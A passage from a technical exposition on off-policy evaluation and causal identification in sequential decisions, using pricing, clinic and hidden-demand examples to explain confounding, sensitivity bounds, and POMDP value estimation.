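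The test explains why the two kinds of bactrim plan differ. Under a fixed plan, L_2 has no directed path to survival, so the analyst needs only the distribution of survival at fixed doses. A plan that reacts to PCP gives L_2 such a path, so the analyst needs the joint distribution of PCP and survival, which Tian shows is not recoverable.

Pearl suggested computing a reactive plan's value from two distributions, that of the outcome given the observations and that of the observations themselves, both with the decisions fixed by intervention. The two are multiplied and the products summed. Tian shows by example that this method can fail even when the value is recoverable, so recovering the value does not always require both distributions.

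The example has three test results L_1, L_2, L_3 and three treatments A_1, A_2, A_3. The policy bases each treatment on the latest test result alone. The outcome depends on A_1, A_3 and L_3. In the logs, doctors also considered A_2 when choosing A_3. A hidden cause affects both A_1 and L_2, and A_1 also affects L_2 directly, so the effect of A_1 on L_2 cannot be recovered from the logs. Another hidden cause affects both A_2 and L_3.

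Pearl's first ingredient is available, because the distribution of the outcome given the tests is simply P(y | a_1, a_3, l_3). The second isn't, because it includes the response of L_2 to A_1. But the policy ignores A_2 when it chooses A_3, so neither A_2 nor L_2 can influence the outcome any longer. Leaving them out gives

P_g(y) = Σ_{l_1, l_3} P(l_1) P(l_3) P(y | A_1 = g_1(l_1), A_3 = g_3(l_3), L_3 = l_3).

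The missing information concerned L_2, which does not affect this policy's value. If the policy's third rule also depended on the second treatment, L_2 would matter again, and the value would in general be unrecoverable.

Tian's reduction is useful because algorithms already exist for the problem with fixed decisions. These algorithms divide the variables into groups connected by bidirected edges. In the pricing graph with early bookings, the groups are {A_1, A_2}, {L_2} and {R_3}. The logs determine the joint behaviour of each group given its inputs. For the two prices, this behaviour is P(a_1) P(a_2 | a_1, l_2).

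The algorithm then tries to isolate the parts that the new policy leaves in place. If the policy sets only A_1, the algorithm isolates the behaviour of A_2 by summing the product over a_1, which gives the inner sum of the front-door formula above. If there is an arrow A_1 → A_2, the algorithm can't take this sum, because a_1 is also an input to A_2. No other step applies, so the algorithm reports failure.

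### Complete algorithms and complete criteria

The failure report is conclusive because the algorithms are *complete*. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) explains that if a complete algorithm fails, no other method can succeed under the same model. A *sound* algorithm returns only correct formulas.

Pearl's *do-calculus* is one way to derive effects from a graph. Its three rules state when an analyst may drop an observation, treat an intervention as an observation, or drop an intervention. In 1995, Pearl and Robins called the completeness of these rules a conjecture. Bareinboim and colleagues credit the proofs to two 2006 papers, one by Shpitser and Pearl and the other by Huang and Valtorta.

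A criterion can also be complete for only one type of formula. *Complete Graphical Criterion for Sequential Covariate Adjustment in Causal Inference* (Jung, Park and Lee, 2024) gives such a criterion for formulas of the Pearl–Robins kind, which average over covariates stage by stage. A sequence of covariate sets satisfies the criterion if and only if the formula is correct for every distribution that fits the graph. The criterion covers fixed plans with one or several outcomes.

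Earlier criteria of this type were sound but missed some valid cases because they rejected every covariate that the current decision affects. Jung and colleagues reject such a covariate only if it lies on a causal path from the decision to the outcome, or is an effect of something on that path. They give an example in which the formula is correct although one covariate is an effect of the second decision. A split graph can't confirm this, because it doesn't contain the recorded covariate. Their procedure constructs a valid sequence whenever one exists, with no unnecessary variables, in time proportional to the number of decisions times the size of the graph.

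If their criterion rejects every sequence, no formula of this type is valid, but the effect may still be recoverable. This happens to the company that sets only the opening price when staff react to early bookings. Every covariate that could block the path A_1 ↔ A_2 → R_3 lies on the causal path from the opening price to revenue, so the analyst has no valid covariate to adjust for, but the front-door formula still recovers the effect.

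For adaptive policies, Bareinboim and colleagues give a *sequential back-door criterion*. At each decision, the earlier decisions and all the states so far must block every back-door path from that decision to the reward, in the graph where later decisions follow the policy. The criterion requires this for every policy in the class under study. If it is met, inverse propensity weighting and dynamic programming both give the right value.

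This criterion applies only to the path to the reward and doesn't require memorylessness, so some problems satisfy it but fail Andersen and Zhao's conditions. But its formula conditions on every past decision and state, while theirs conditions only on the current ones.

Bareinboim and colleagues order the conditions from least to most general. Data from an experiment with known rules always satisfy the assumption of no unmeasured confounder, and data that satisfy this assumption always pass the sequential back-door criterion. The reverse is not always true in either case. Some recoverable problems fail even the sequential back-door criterion, as the front-door graph shows.

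Even a complete algorithm's finding that a value cannot be recovered depends on the policies and assumptions considered. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* argues for completeness when the policy's rules can be arbitrary functions of their inputs, and notes that it may fail for a narrower class. For example, a bactrim rule that is allowed to use PCP but never does is a fixed plan, and its value is recoverable. The finding also assumes that the analyst knows nothing beyond the graph. Restrictions on the form of the relationships, such as demand that is linear in price, can exclude one of the two competing models and make recovery possible.

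## Competitor prices known only to the seller: no state works

In the linked-price example, the hidden sales target did no harm once the policy set both prices, because the target affected revenue only through those prices. A hidden cause that acts directly on customers is harder to deal with. Andersen and Zhao give the example of staff who hear by word of mouth what rival shipping lines charge and react when they set their own price A_t. Customers compare prices too, so the rivals' prices also affect the bookings B_{t+1}. Because nobody records the rivals' prices in the database, they are a hidden common cause, which adds the edge A_t ↔ B_{t+1} to the basic pricing graph.

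### Why no state passes

The dynamic back-door condition fails for every state. If bookings are among the new variables, the back-door path A_t ↔ B_{t+1} has no intermediate variable to condition on. If only revenue counts as a new variable, the path is A_t ↔ B_{t+1} → R_{t+1}. Conditioning on the bookings would block this path, but they arrive after the decision, so they cannot belong to S_t.

A longer history doesn't help, because past prices and bookings do not lie on either path. If rivals change their prices slowly, the past may help an analyst guess them, but staff still react to the part the analyst can't guess. More generally, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) states that the effects of decisions in MDPs with hidden causes remain unidentified even if the analyst includes the whole past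 at every step.

Dynamic unconfoundedness, the weaker condition on the split graph, also fails. In the linked-price example, replacing later decisions cut the problematic path, but the path here doesn't pass through a later decision.

This does not prove that recovery is impossible, since the front-door formulas worked in graphs where no state passed. Proving impossibility requires a pair of models, as in the capacity example.

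### Two models, one set of logs

Let A = 1 be a low price and A = 0 the standard price. Let the reward B be 1 if the ship fills and 0 if it doesn't.

**Only rivals' prices affect demand.** Each week, a fair coin flip determines whether rivals are expensive. Staff charge the low price in exactly the weeks when rivals are expensive, hoping to win their customers. The ship fills with probability 0.9 when rivals are expensive and 0.1 when they are cheap, whatever the company charges.

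Staff toss a fair coin to choose between the low price and the standard price. The ship fills with probability 0.9 at the low price and 0.1 at the standard price, and rivals have no influence.

Both models produce these logs:

| Price | Ship | Share of weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Full | 45% |
| Low | Not full | 5% |
| Standard | Full | 5% |
| Standard | Not full | 45% |

In both models, P(B = 1 | A = 1) = 0.9. But always charging the low price fills 0.5 ships a week in the first model and 0.9 in the second, which is 26 ships a year compared with about 47.

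Both models use only edges that the graph permits. In both, the weeks are independent, so the models agree on the distribution of the complete record over any number of weeks, as well as on the table. Therefore, no formula that uses only the logs can be right for both.

More logged data would only make the analyst more confident in the 0.9, whether or not it is right. A small experiment would be more informative. If the company charged the low price in 20 randomly chosen weeks, about 18 ships would fill if the price matters and about 10 if it doesn't.

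### Markov data that mislead

The logs above satisfy the Markov property trivially, because nothing carries over from week to week. The inventory example of Bareinboim and colleagues has a state that does carry over, and its equations show how logs can satisfy the Markov property and still hide the effect of every decision.

The stock S and the order X are each 0 or 1. A hidden operating error U equals 1 on 90% of days. Write ⊕ for the operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The manager's order and the day's profit are

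X = S ⊕ U and Y = S ⊕ X ⊕ U ⊕ W,

where W is independent noise that equals 1 on 10% of days. In the logs, S ⊕ X always equals U, so the first three terms of the profit cancel and Y = W. Average profit is therefore 0.1 for every combination of stock and order. If each day's profit counts for 90% of the previous day's, every rule appears to be worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.

A new rule does not react to the error, so the terms no longer cancel. If the rule sets X = S, the profit is U ⊕ W, which averages 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 a day, for a total of 8.2. The opposite rule earns 0.18 a day, for a total of 1.8.

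Bareinboim and colleagues print 9 instead of 1 for each value computed from the logs, and they report that a planner using the logs would choose the opposite rule. Since all the values are equal, this choice only breaks a tie arbitrarily. The logs would actually mislead the planner if keeping the order equal to the stock cost 0.01 a day. The values computed from the logs would then be 0.09 a day for that rule and 0.10 for the opposite, and a planner who trusted them would choose the opposite rule and earn 0.18 a day instead of 0.81.

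The clinic example with unrecorded ages needs no such change. If each patient is a new step and the state is constant, the logs are Markov, but the treatment that cures 30% of the population looks better in them than the one that cures 40%.

Bareinboim and colleagues show in general that, for every such process, there is another with the same logged transitions and average rewards that responds differently to intervention. In the inventory example, this second process has profit Y = W whatever anyone orders, so the true value of every rule is 1.

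The twin's stock must also match the logs, where tomorrow's stock is 1 with probability 0.9 if today's stock and order are both 1, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The twin as printed omits the order from its stock equation, so it does not match the logs when the stock is 1 and the order is 0, but adding the order to the equation fixes the example.

### What the logs still rule out

As in the alcohol example, the logs can still bound the value. In half of all weeks, staff charged the low price and 90% of ships filled. A policy of always charging it would have changed nothing in those weeks. In the other half, the logs show what happened at the standard price but not what the low price would have done. If q is the unknown share of those ships that would have filled, then

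value = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × q.

Since q lies between 0 and 1, the value lies between 0.45 and 0.95. The logs can't narrow this range, because for every q some model fits them. The same calculation for the standard price gives a range from 0.05 to 0.55. The two ranges overlap, so the logs don't show which price is better, although the low price is at most 0.1 worse and may be as much as 0.9 better.

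Staff fill half of their ships. Choosing prices by coin toss, with each price used as often as the staff use it, could fill anywhere from 25% to 75%, depending on how well the staff timed their prices.

Knowing the market can narrow the range. If lowering the price never loses a booking, every ship that filled at the standard price would also have filled at the low one. Then q is at least 0.1 and the value is at least 0.5.

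Such bounds can also show that a simulator is inaccurate. The thesis *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* derives bounds for sequences of decisions that hold however strong the hidden causes are, and uses them to test digital twins, which are simulations of a particular real system. If a simulated shipping market predicted that always charging the low price would fill 97% of ships, the bounds from these logs would show that the prediction is wrong.

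### Limiting the strength of the hidden cause

The assumption-free range allows for staff who know almost everything about coming demand. A *sensitivity model* restricts how much their private information can affect what they do. Bruns-Smith and Zhou use the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced. It sets a number Λ ≥ 1 and assumes that, in every state s and for every value u of the hidden cause,

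1/Λ ≤ odds(A = 1 | s, u) / odds(A = 1 | s) ≤ Λ,

where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Λ = 1 means no confounding. In the pricing example the overall odds of a low price are even, so Λ = 2 allows private information to move its probability to anywhere between one third and two thirds.

Inverse propensity weighting normally gives each low-price week a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, so that these weeks stand for all weeks. With Λ = 2, the correct weight of a week can be anywhere from 1.5 to 3, though the average must still be 2. In the worst case, the low-price weeks with unfilled ships have a weight of 3. They are 10% of the low-price weeks, so they contribute 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to the average. Weeks with full ships contribute the remaining 1.7, and the value is 1.7/2 = 0.85. In the best case, weeks with unfilled ships have a weight of 1.5, and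 the value is 0.925.

| Limit Λ | Always the low price | Always the standard price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.85 to 0.925 | 0.075 to 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.70 to 0.94 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.50 to 0.944 | 0.056 to 0.50 |
| None | 0.45 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

The low price is better for any Λ below 9. At Λ = 9, the logs fit a market in which price has no effect and staff correctly guess in 90% of weeks whether the ship will fill. Someone who believes the low price is useless must therefore believe that staff are at least that well informed. In the model in which rivals fill the ships, the rivals' prices completely determine the staff's choice, which no finite Λ allows.

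The data don't determine Λ, so Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest judging it against recorded variables. In lung cancer prevention, for example, they think it very unlikely that any unrecorded variable matters more than whether the patient smokes. A shipping analyst could measure how much last week's bookings shift the odds of a low price and treat that as the upper limit for hidden influences. This reasoning is weaker for competitor prices, which might well matter more to staff than any recorded variable.

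Bruns-Smith and Zhou limit the staff's behaviour rather than the market's response because practitioners may know something about how past decisions were made. Robust reinforcement learning often assumes instead that the true transition probabilities lie within some distance of the estimated ones, but practitioners have little basis for choosing that distance.

### How the bounds widen over many weeks

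If each week's bookings depend only on that week's price and a new hidden cause, the uncertainty adds up across weeks. Over 52 weeks of low prices, the assumption-free range is 23.4 to 49.4 full ships, and with Λ = 2 it is 44.2 to 48.1.

The assumption-free range is much wider if customers remember earlier prices and the hidden cause can persist. Suppose we want the probability that the last ship of a season fills when every price has been low, and that it filled in 90% of the logged seasons with that price history. Staff choose the low price half the time, so only a quarter of two-week records match the plan, and the range is 0.225 to 0.975. With ten weeks, fewer than one record in a thousand matches, and the range is practically 0 to 1.

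A sensitivity model slows this widening but doesn't stop it. With ten fair choices, a record that matches the plan has a usual weight of 1,024 (2^10). If Λ = 2 applies separately at each decision, the correct weight could be anywhere from about 58 (1.5^10) to 59,049 (3^10). Bruns-Smith and Zhou note that the bias from persistent hidden causes can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* avoids this growth by assuming that hidden causes affect only one decision.

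Bruns-Smith and Zhou instead require the hidden causes to be *memoryless*, depending on the past only through the recorded state. Their method can then work backwards one period at a time, fitting a regression for the worst value consistent with Λ. Each regression gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as in the calculation above. They demonstrate the method in simulations and on hospital records of patients with sepsis.

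Rivals' prices probably persist from one week to the next. If so, earlier weeks would help predict bookings even after conditioning on the current state. Bruns-Smith and Zhou's test checks for this dependence. If the test finds it, the analyst can add more past weeks to the state and test again. If the main worry is a hidden cause that lasts throughout and the test rejects the Markov property, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise against using their own bounds and recommend better measurement or a model with a hidden state.

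### Learning from the worst case and the best case

Recent algorithms use assumption-free bounds to choose policies as well as to evaluate them. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a lower bound on Q(s, x), the best total reward obtainable after taking decision x in state s:

Q(s, x) = P(x | s) × [r(s, x) + γ E(max_{x'} Q(s', x') | s, x)] + (1 − P(x | s)) × [a + γ min_{s'} max_{x'} Q(s', x')].

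Here r is the average logged reward, s' is the next state, a is the lowest possible reward and γ is the weight on the future. The equation uses what happened next when the logged decision was x, and otherwise substitutes the lowest reward and the worst next state.

For a single week of the pricing example, this gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45, the lower bound found above. Over infinitely many weeks, with γ = 0.9 and no state to track, the lower bound is 4.5 and the upper bound is 9.5. The two models' true values are 5 and 9.

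The paper's algorithm, Causal-DQN, trains a neural network to approximate this bound. It was tested on twelve Atari games in which a skilled program sees the whole screen and the learner sees only part of it. In Pong, the learner can't see the opponent. The skilled program tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so central shots look better in the logs than they are. Similarly, if staff lower their price only when rivals' prices are high, price cuts look better in the logs than they are.

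After a million steps of training, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 times the skilled program's score across the twelve games and beat that program in seven of them. Three versions of the standard algorithm averaged between 0.09 and 0.13 times the program's score. One of these, which learned by playing the masked games itself, began to improve later, usually after about three million steps, so part of its deficit was due to slower learning.

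The scores are impressive, but they don't show that the bound corrects confounding in general. The equation assumes a fresh hidden cause at each step, whereas the opponent in Pong stays on the screen from one frame to the next. The bound also favours whatever the logged player did often, because it gives little weight to the results of a decision with a small P(x | s). Some of the gain may therefore come from staying close to a skilled player's habits. The comparison can't separate that effect from robustness to confounding, because all three baselines are versions of the standard algorithm.

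In the clinic, the same preference would lead to the wrong treatment. Doctors gave treatment 1 to 80% of patients, and 37.5% of those recovered, so the lower bound on its recovery rate is 30%, while the lower bound for treatment 0 is zero. A learner that maximises the lower bound would choose treatment 1 and cure 30% of patients, although treatment 0 would cure 40%.

Upper bounds are useful when a learner can still experiment. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, replace the worst reward and next state in the equation with the best ones, which gives an optimistic value Φ(s) for each state. During training, the learner receives an extra reward of γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for moving from s to s'. Extra rewards of this form steer the learner towards promising states without changing which policy is best, though a poor bound may slow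 learning.

This safeguard matters because the method relies on approximations. For example, when decisions are continuous, it averages over logged decisions instead of taking the maximum in the equation, so the result may not be an upper bound.

Juliani and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots in two standard collections of control tasks, MuJoCo and Adroit. In one task, a hopping robot must learn without seeing the angle of its thigh joint, which the program that produced the logs could see. A standard learner without this angle reached less than half the performance of one with full information. Across the tasks, the method consistently beat both learning without reward shaping and two shaping methods that ignore confounding.

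### Decisions and states missing from the logs

A value can also be unrecoverable because positivity fails. If staff never charged less than 900 dollars, two models can predict the same bookings at every price of 900 or more but completely different bookings at 800. Without further assumptions, the share of full ships under a policy that always charges 800 could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

The logs can also lack a combination of decisions. If customers remember last week's price and staff always returned to the standard price after a low one, the logs might contain hundreds of low-price weeks but never two in a row. Evaluating a policy of always charging the low price requires data on consecutive low-price weeks.

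Researchers measure such gaps by comparing how often each state and decision would occur under the new policy with how often it occurs in the logs. If the policy would spend 20% of its time in a situation that makes up 1% of the logs, the ratio is 20, and it becomes infinite if the logs never include that situation. In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) notes that reliable improvement is then impossible without further assumptions, and recommends estimating coverage before deploying a policy and holding it back if coverage is poor.

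An analyst can make that check because missing coverage appears in the data as an empty or nearly empty cell. With a short file, it may be unclear whether a price is impossible or only rare, but if staff charge it once in a thousand weeks, a longer file will eventually contain it. The analyst can also avoid the gap by considering only policies that stay within the logged prices, or fill it by assuming a demand curve.

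Confounding does not show up in the logs this way. In the two-model example, both prices are equally common and no cell of the table is empty. Fu and colleagues therefore treat hidden causes and poor coverage as separate problems. They address hidden causes with instrumental variables, a type of extra data that can sometimes restore recovery, and poor coverage with caution about decisions that the logs rarely contain. Juliani and colleagues found that such caution alone was not enough in their hopping task, where conservative Q-learning, a popular method that lowers the estimated value of rarely logged decisions, did not overcome the confounding.

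Recording the hidden cause can replace confounding with a gap in the data. Suppose rivals' prices really do affect how full the ships are, and the company adds those prices to its database. The confounding disappears, but the new column shows that staff never charged the low price when rivals were cheap. The logs still can't show what a low price would do in those weeks, but the analyst now knows where the data is missing and can try the low price in a few weeks like these.

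## Hidden demand: a process that is only partly observed

Staff may know no more about market demand than the analyst does, unlike in the competitor-price example, where they knew something that was never recorded in the database. Suppose true demand H_t persists from week to week and nobody observes it directly. Each week the company records a noisy estimate X_t, which staff may look at when they set the price A_t. Revenue R_{t+1} depends on the price and true demand, both of which also influence next week's demand H_{t+1}. This is a *partially observed Markov decision process* (POMDP), an MDP whose state can be seen only through measurements.

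Suppose the market works as follows:

- Demand is strong or weak. With probability 0.8 it carries over unchanged to the next week. Otherwise it becomes strong if the current price is low and weak if the price is high.
- The estimate is correct 75% of the time.
- The high price brings in 90,000 dollars when demand is strong and 50,000 when it is weak.
- In the logs, staff choose between the two prices by tossing a fair coin, so demand is strong in half of all weeks.

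If the company always charges the high price, demand eventually turns weak and stays weak. In the long run this policy earns 50,000 dollars a week.

### Why a short state fails

The obvious state is the latest estimate, S_t = {X_t}. Andersen and Zhao point to the path

R_{t+2} ← H_{t+1} ← H_t → X_t.

At time t+1 the state is {X_{t+1}}, which no longer includes the previous estimate X_t. The path from X_t through the two hidden variables has no collider, and we cannot condition on those variables, so the path stays open and memorylessness fails.

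Older estimates carry extra information about current demand. When this week's estimate is strong, demand is strong 88% of the time if last week's estimate was also strong, but only 56% of the time if it was weak. Adding last week's estimate to the state is not enough, because the estimate before it still matters. After two strong estimates in a row, the chance of strong demand is 92% if the estimate before them was strong and 79% if it was weak. The influence of earlier estimates shrinks with each week but never reaches zero, so only the full history contains all the relevant information.

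The error can be large. With the state {X_t}, the product formula gives the always-high policy a long-run value of 68,750 dollars a week, which is barely more accurate than the 70,000 that an empty state gives. In the logs, demand is strong in half of all weeks, so three quarters of the estimates of strong demand are correct. Under the always-high policy, demand ends up permanently weak and every estimate of strong demand is wrong, but the formula still counts three quarters of them as correct.

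If prices had no effect on demand and staff looked only at the current estimate, memorylessness would still fail. The formula with {X_t} would nevertheless give the right average revenue, because the policy would not change the relation between estimates and demand found in the logs.

### What staff knew when they set the price

Researchers use the name POMDP for two different situations, and the full history solves only one of them.

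In an *unconfounded* POMDP, the logged decisions depend only on recorded variables and chance. The full history is then a valid state, as in the alcohol example, and the g-formula gives the value. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* (Hu and Wager, 2021) gives the example of a health app that sends prompts at random, with probabilities that depend on recorded facts such as whether the user is driving. The user's hidden mood affects the response, but it cannot affect which prompts the app sends.

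Long histories are again the drawback, and algorithms built for MDPs do not avoid it. These algorithms usually require that, for every state, the ratio of how often the policy visits it to how often it appears in the logs not be large. *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* (Zhang and Jiang, 2024) shows that when the state is the whole history, this ratio equals the product of all the inverse propensity weights so far, which doubles every week in the market.

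In a *confounded* POMDP, whoever made the decisions saw the hidden state or something close to it. The path A_t ← H_t → R_{t+1} then contains no recorded variable. Suppose staff can sense true demand and charge the high price in 90% of strong weeks and 10% of weak ones. Suppose also that after a particular history, demand is strong 60% of the time. Among the weeks with this history in which staff charged the high price, the share with strong demand was 0.54/(0.54 + 0.04), or 93%. The g-formula would predict revenue of about 87,000 dollars from a high price, but a company that set this price regardless of demand would earn 74,000.

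No other formula can recover the policy's value in general, as the two models in the competitor-price example show. Recovery requires something extra, such as recorded proxies for the hidden state that meet further conditions.

An analyst therefore needs to know which estimate staff used to set prices. The full history is a valid state if they used the figure in the database, but not if that figure is a forecast from head office and staff relied on their own sense of the market.

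Methods for one situation do not always work in the other. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (2019) states that traditional methods are "not applicable to partially observable environments", but it studies decisions that depend on the hidden state. In the unconfounded case, one traditional method, importance weighting over the full history, does work. *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs* (Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues, 2022) explains that several methods for confounded POMDPs require decisions to depend *only* on the hidden state, which excludes staff who react to a recorded estimate.

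### In what sense POMDPs are "generally not identified"

Andersen and Zhao conclude that POMDPs are "generally not identified". Taken literally, this conflicts with their theorem. They describe an unconfounded POMDP, in which the logged decision depends only on X_t. The full history then satisfies all three of their conditions, so if positivity also holds, their formula gives the value of any policy over a fixed number of weeks.

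Their reason supports a narrower claim, that no state short of the full history generally passes. This matters a great deal to a company with only one history of 500 weeks, because time-invariance does not help if the state never repeats. Even when the policy's value is identifiable, some other quantities are not. Uehara and colleagues note that the logs do not determine the value of starting from a particular hidden state, because nobody can tell which weeks were in that state.

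For a confounded POMDP the statement is right as it stands, since there the full history fails too.

### A short window when the market forgets quickly

Andersen and Zhao add that approximate inference may be possible if the process mixes sufficiently, and they cite Hu and Wager. Their method, *partial-history importance weighting*, looks back only k decisions. It averages

[Π_{s=0}^{k} g(A_{t-s} | X_{t-s}) / P(A_{t-s} | X_{t-s})] × R_{t+1}

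over all weeks t that have k earlier weeks on file. The weights make the average behave as if the policy had taken over k weeks before the current decision. If the market has mostly forgotten what happened before then, the result is close to the long-run value.

In the market above, the weights keep the weeks in which the current price and the k previous prices were all high:

| Earlier prices matched, k | Result with unlimited data | Share of weeks used |
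|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 66,000 | 25% |
| 2 | 62,800 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 58,200 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 53,400 | 0.2% |
| 12 | 51,400 | 0.01% |

The true value is 50,000. The remaining error is 20,000 × 0.8^k, because 0.8 is the probability that demand carries over from one week to the next. More data cannot remove this error while k stays fixed.

Hu and Wager state the forgetting assumption in terms of a *mixing time* t_0. They assume that one period under either policy multiplies the distance between any two distributions over the observed and hidden variables by at most exp(−1/t_0). In the market this factor is 0.8, so t_0 is about 4.5 weeks. They also assume that the logging probabilities are known and depend only on X_t, and that the policy makes no decision more than e^ζ times as often as the logging policy does in the same situation. In the market, e^ζ = 2.

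With n separate records of T periods each, and expected rewards no larger than M in size, they prove that

bias ≤ 2M exp(−k/t_0), and variance is at most of order exp(ζk) / (n(T − k)).

A longer window lowers the first and raises the second. The best k grows with the logarithm of nT, and the mean squared error then shrinks at the rate

(nT)^{−2/(t_0 ζ + 2)}.

The exponent is about −0.39 in the market, compared with −1 for an ordinary average of independent observations, so halving the typical error takes about 34 times as much data instead of four times.

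No estimator can achieve a better rate across all problems that meet these assumptions. Hu and Wager prove this with a set of ordered hidden states. Treatment usually moves the system up one state, and a single period without treatment returns it to the lowest. Two versions of the problem differ only in the reward in the highest state. A policy that always treats reaches that state far more often than the logging policy does, so the logs contain little evidence about that reward. If the analyst could observe the state, the exponent would be −2/(t_0 ζ + 1), or −1 if that expression is below −1. With the market's values of t_0 and ζ, halving the error would then take about 17 times as much data.

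Analysts rarely know the mixing time, so Hu and Wager choose the window length k with Lepski's method. The method starts from the longest window and keeps shortening it while the confidence intervals for all the windows tried so far share a point. In a simulation with 300 periods per person, the best window grew from three to five as the number of people rose from 100 to 900, and Lepski's method came close to the smallest achievable error.

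The method doesn't help much with slow trends. With a carry-over probability of 0.8, cutting the initial error by 90% takes about ten weeks of matching prices. With a probability of 0.99, it takes about 230 weeks, which is more data than any shipping company has.

Histories can also be similar without sharing the same recent weeks. A *belief* is the probability distribution of the hidden state given the history, which in this market is the chance that demand is strong. Two histories that lead to nearly the same belief call for nearly the same forecast. *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) uses this to derive error bounds that depend on how many small regions it takes to cover the possible beliefs, not on the number of histories. The bounds assume that the policy and its value change only gradually with the belief. A rule that switches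 prices abruptly when the chance of strong demand passes 50% would violate this assumption.

### Letting future observations stand in for demand

Uehara and colleagues avoid long products of weights in a different way. If demand were visible, the analyst could work with V(H_t), the expected discounted revenue from following the policy when demand is H_t. Since it is hidden, they look for a function b of observations from week t onwards that has the right average at each level of demand:

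E[b(F_t) | H_t] = V(H_t).

Here F_t contains the current estimate and possibly some later prices and estimates from the logs (X_t, A_t, X_{t+1} and so on). The function b is called a *future-dependent value function*. Because it is used only to analyze logged data, it can depend on observations that a decision-maker would not yet have.

The definition involves hidden demand, so the analyst cannot use it directly. Uehara and colleagues derive an equation that contains only recorded variables. Let w_t = g(A_t | X_t)/P(A_t | X_t) be the weight for a single decision, γ the discount factor, and Z_t a few observations and decisions from before week t. Then

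E[w_t {R_{t+1} + γ b(F_{t+1})} − b(F_t) | Z_t] = 0.

With H_t in place of Z_t, this is the usual MDP equation, in which the current value equals this week's revenue plus the discounted value next week. Given H_t, this week's estimate, price and revenue, and everything in later weeks, are independent of the past. The equation therefore still holds after averaging over the levels of demand that are possible given Z_t.

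In the market, the current estimate is enough for F_t and last week's estimate is enough for Z_t. Let γ = 0.75 and count revenue in thousands of dollars. The logs supply these figures:

| Last week's estimate | Chance that this week's estimate is strong | Average revenue at the high price | Chance that next week's estimate is strong after a high price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 78 | 53% |
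| Weak | 40% | 62 | 37% |

Each row gives one equation for the always-high policy:

0.6 b(strong) + 0.4 b(weak) = 78 + 0.75 × [0.53 b(strong) + 0.47 b(weak)]

0.4 b(strong) + 0.6 b(weak) = 62 + 0.75 × [0.37 b(strong) + 0.63 b(weak)]

The solution is b(strong) = 350 and b(weak) = 150. If the first week's estimate is equally likely to be strong or weak, the policy's value is the average, 250. This is correct because the policy is worth 300 starting from strong demand and 200 starting from weak demand. The product formula with the state {X_t} would give about 276.

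The numbers 350 and 150 are further apart than 300 and 200 to compensate for errors in the estimate. When demand is strong, the estimate is correct only three quarters of the time, so the average is 0.75 × 350 + 0.25 × 150 = 300.

### When the equation has a usable solution

Uehara and colleagues prove that any solution gives the right value under three conditions.

With finitely many hidden states, a solution exists if the distributions of F_t given each state are linearly independent. One estimate with two possible values can meet this condition for two levels of demand but not for three. Adding next week's estimate gives four possible combinations, so a longer future can meet the condition for more levels.

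**The past is informative.** If a function of the hidden state averages to zero given each value of Z_t, the function must be zero everywhere. Without this condition, errors at different levels of demand could cancel. If last week's estimate did not help predict this week's demand, the two rows of the table would be identical, leaving one equation for two unknowns. Z_t plays the role of an instrumental variable.

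The logs must overlap with the policy, meaning that they include the hidden states the policy reaches and that the single-decision weights are finite. Always charging the high price makes weak demand at most twice as common as in the logs, however long the policy runs, while the weight on a full history doubles every week.

Even when a solution exists, it can be useless in practice. If the estimate were correct only 51% of the time, b(strong) would be 2,750 and b(weak) would be −2,250. Their average would still be 250, but small errors in the logged frequencies would swamp it. Zhang and Jiang show that some natural constructions of b grow exponentially with the number of remaining decisions. They prove that b stays moderate if the logged futures distinguish well enough between the hidden states that matter for the policy. A similar condition on the logged histories ensures that errors at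 the hidden states can be detected.

### When staff remember earlier weeks

The equation for b also relies on staff reacting only to the current estimate. If they look at earlier weeks too, the past affects the price they set even when H_t is known, and the averaging step fails. The value is still identifiable from the full history, but H_t alone may no longer be enough.

Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, show that if the logging policy has no memory, fitting a complete model of the hidden process by maximum likelihood can evaluate even policies that use the whole history, without an exponential amount of data. This again requires informative histories and futures. They conjecture that the guarantee fails when the logging policy has memory and revealing the state takes several future observations.

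*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) proved the conjecture with a simple example. An agent's first step forward leads to one of two lanes that look identical, depending on an unknown feature of the environment. Gates along the way put the agent in a known lane, which erases the effect of that first step. The policy under evaluation never uses a gate, and its value is either 0.25 or 0.75. A logged run is informative only if it also avoids every gate, and the share of such runs falls by a third with each extra step. For a 90% chance of choosing the right value, the best possible estimator needs 43 logged runs when there are four steps and 143,982 when there are 24. Seven runs of the policy under evaluation would be enough at either length.

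The value in this example is identifiable at every length, since enough logged runs would always determine it. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing After Overwriting*, give a second construction in which the required number of runs quadruples with each step. They also find a condition that rules out such cases when histories and decisions are well covered. The condition is that a function like b gives the right value after each particular history, not just on average over the histories that lead to the same hidden state, and does not take extreme values too often.

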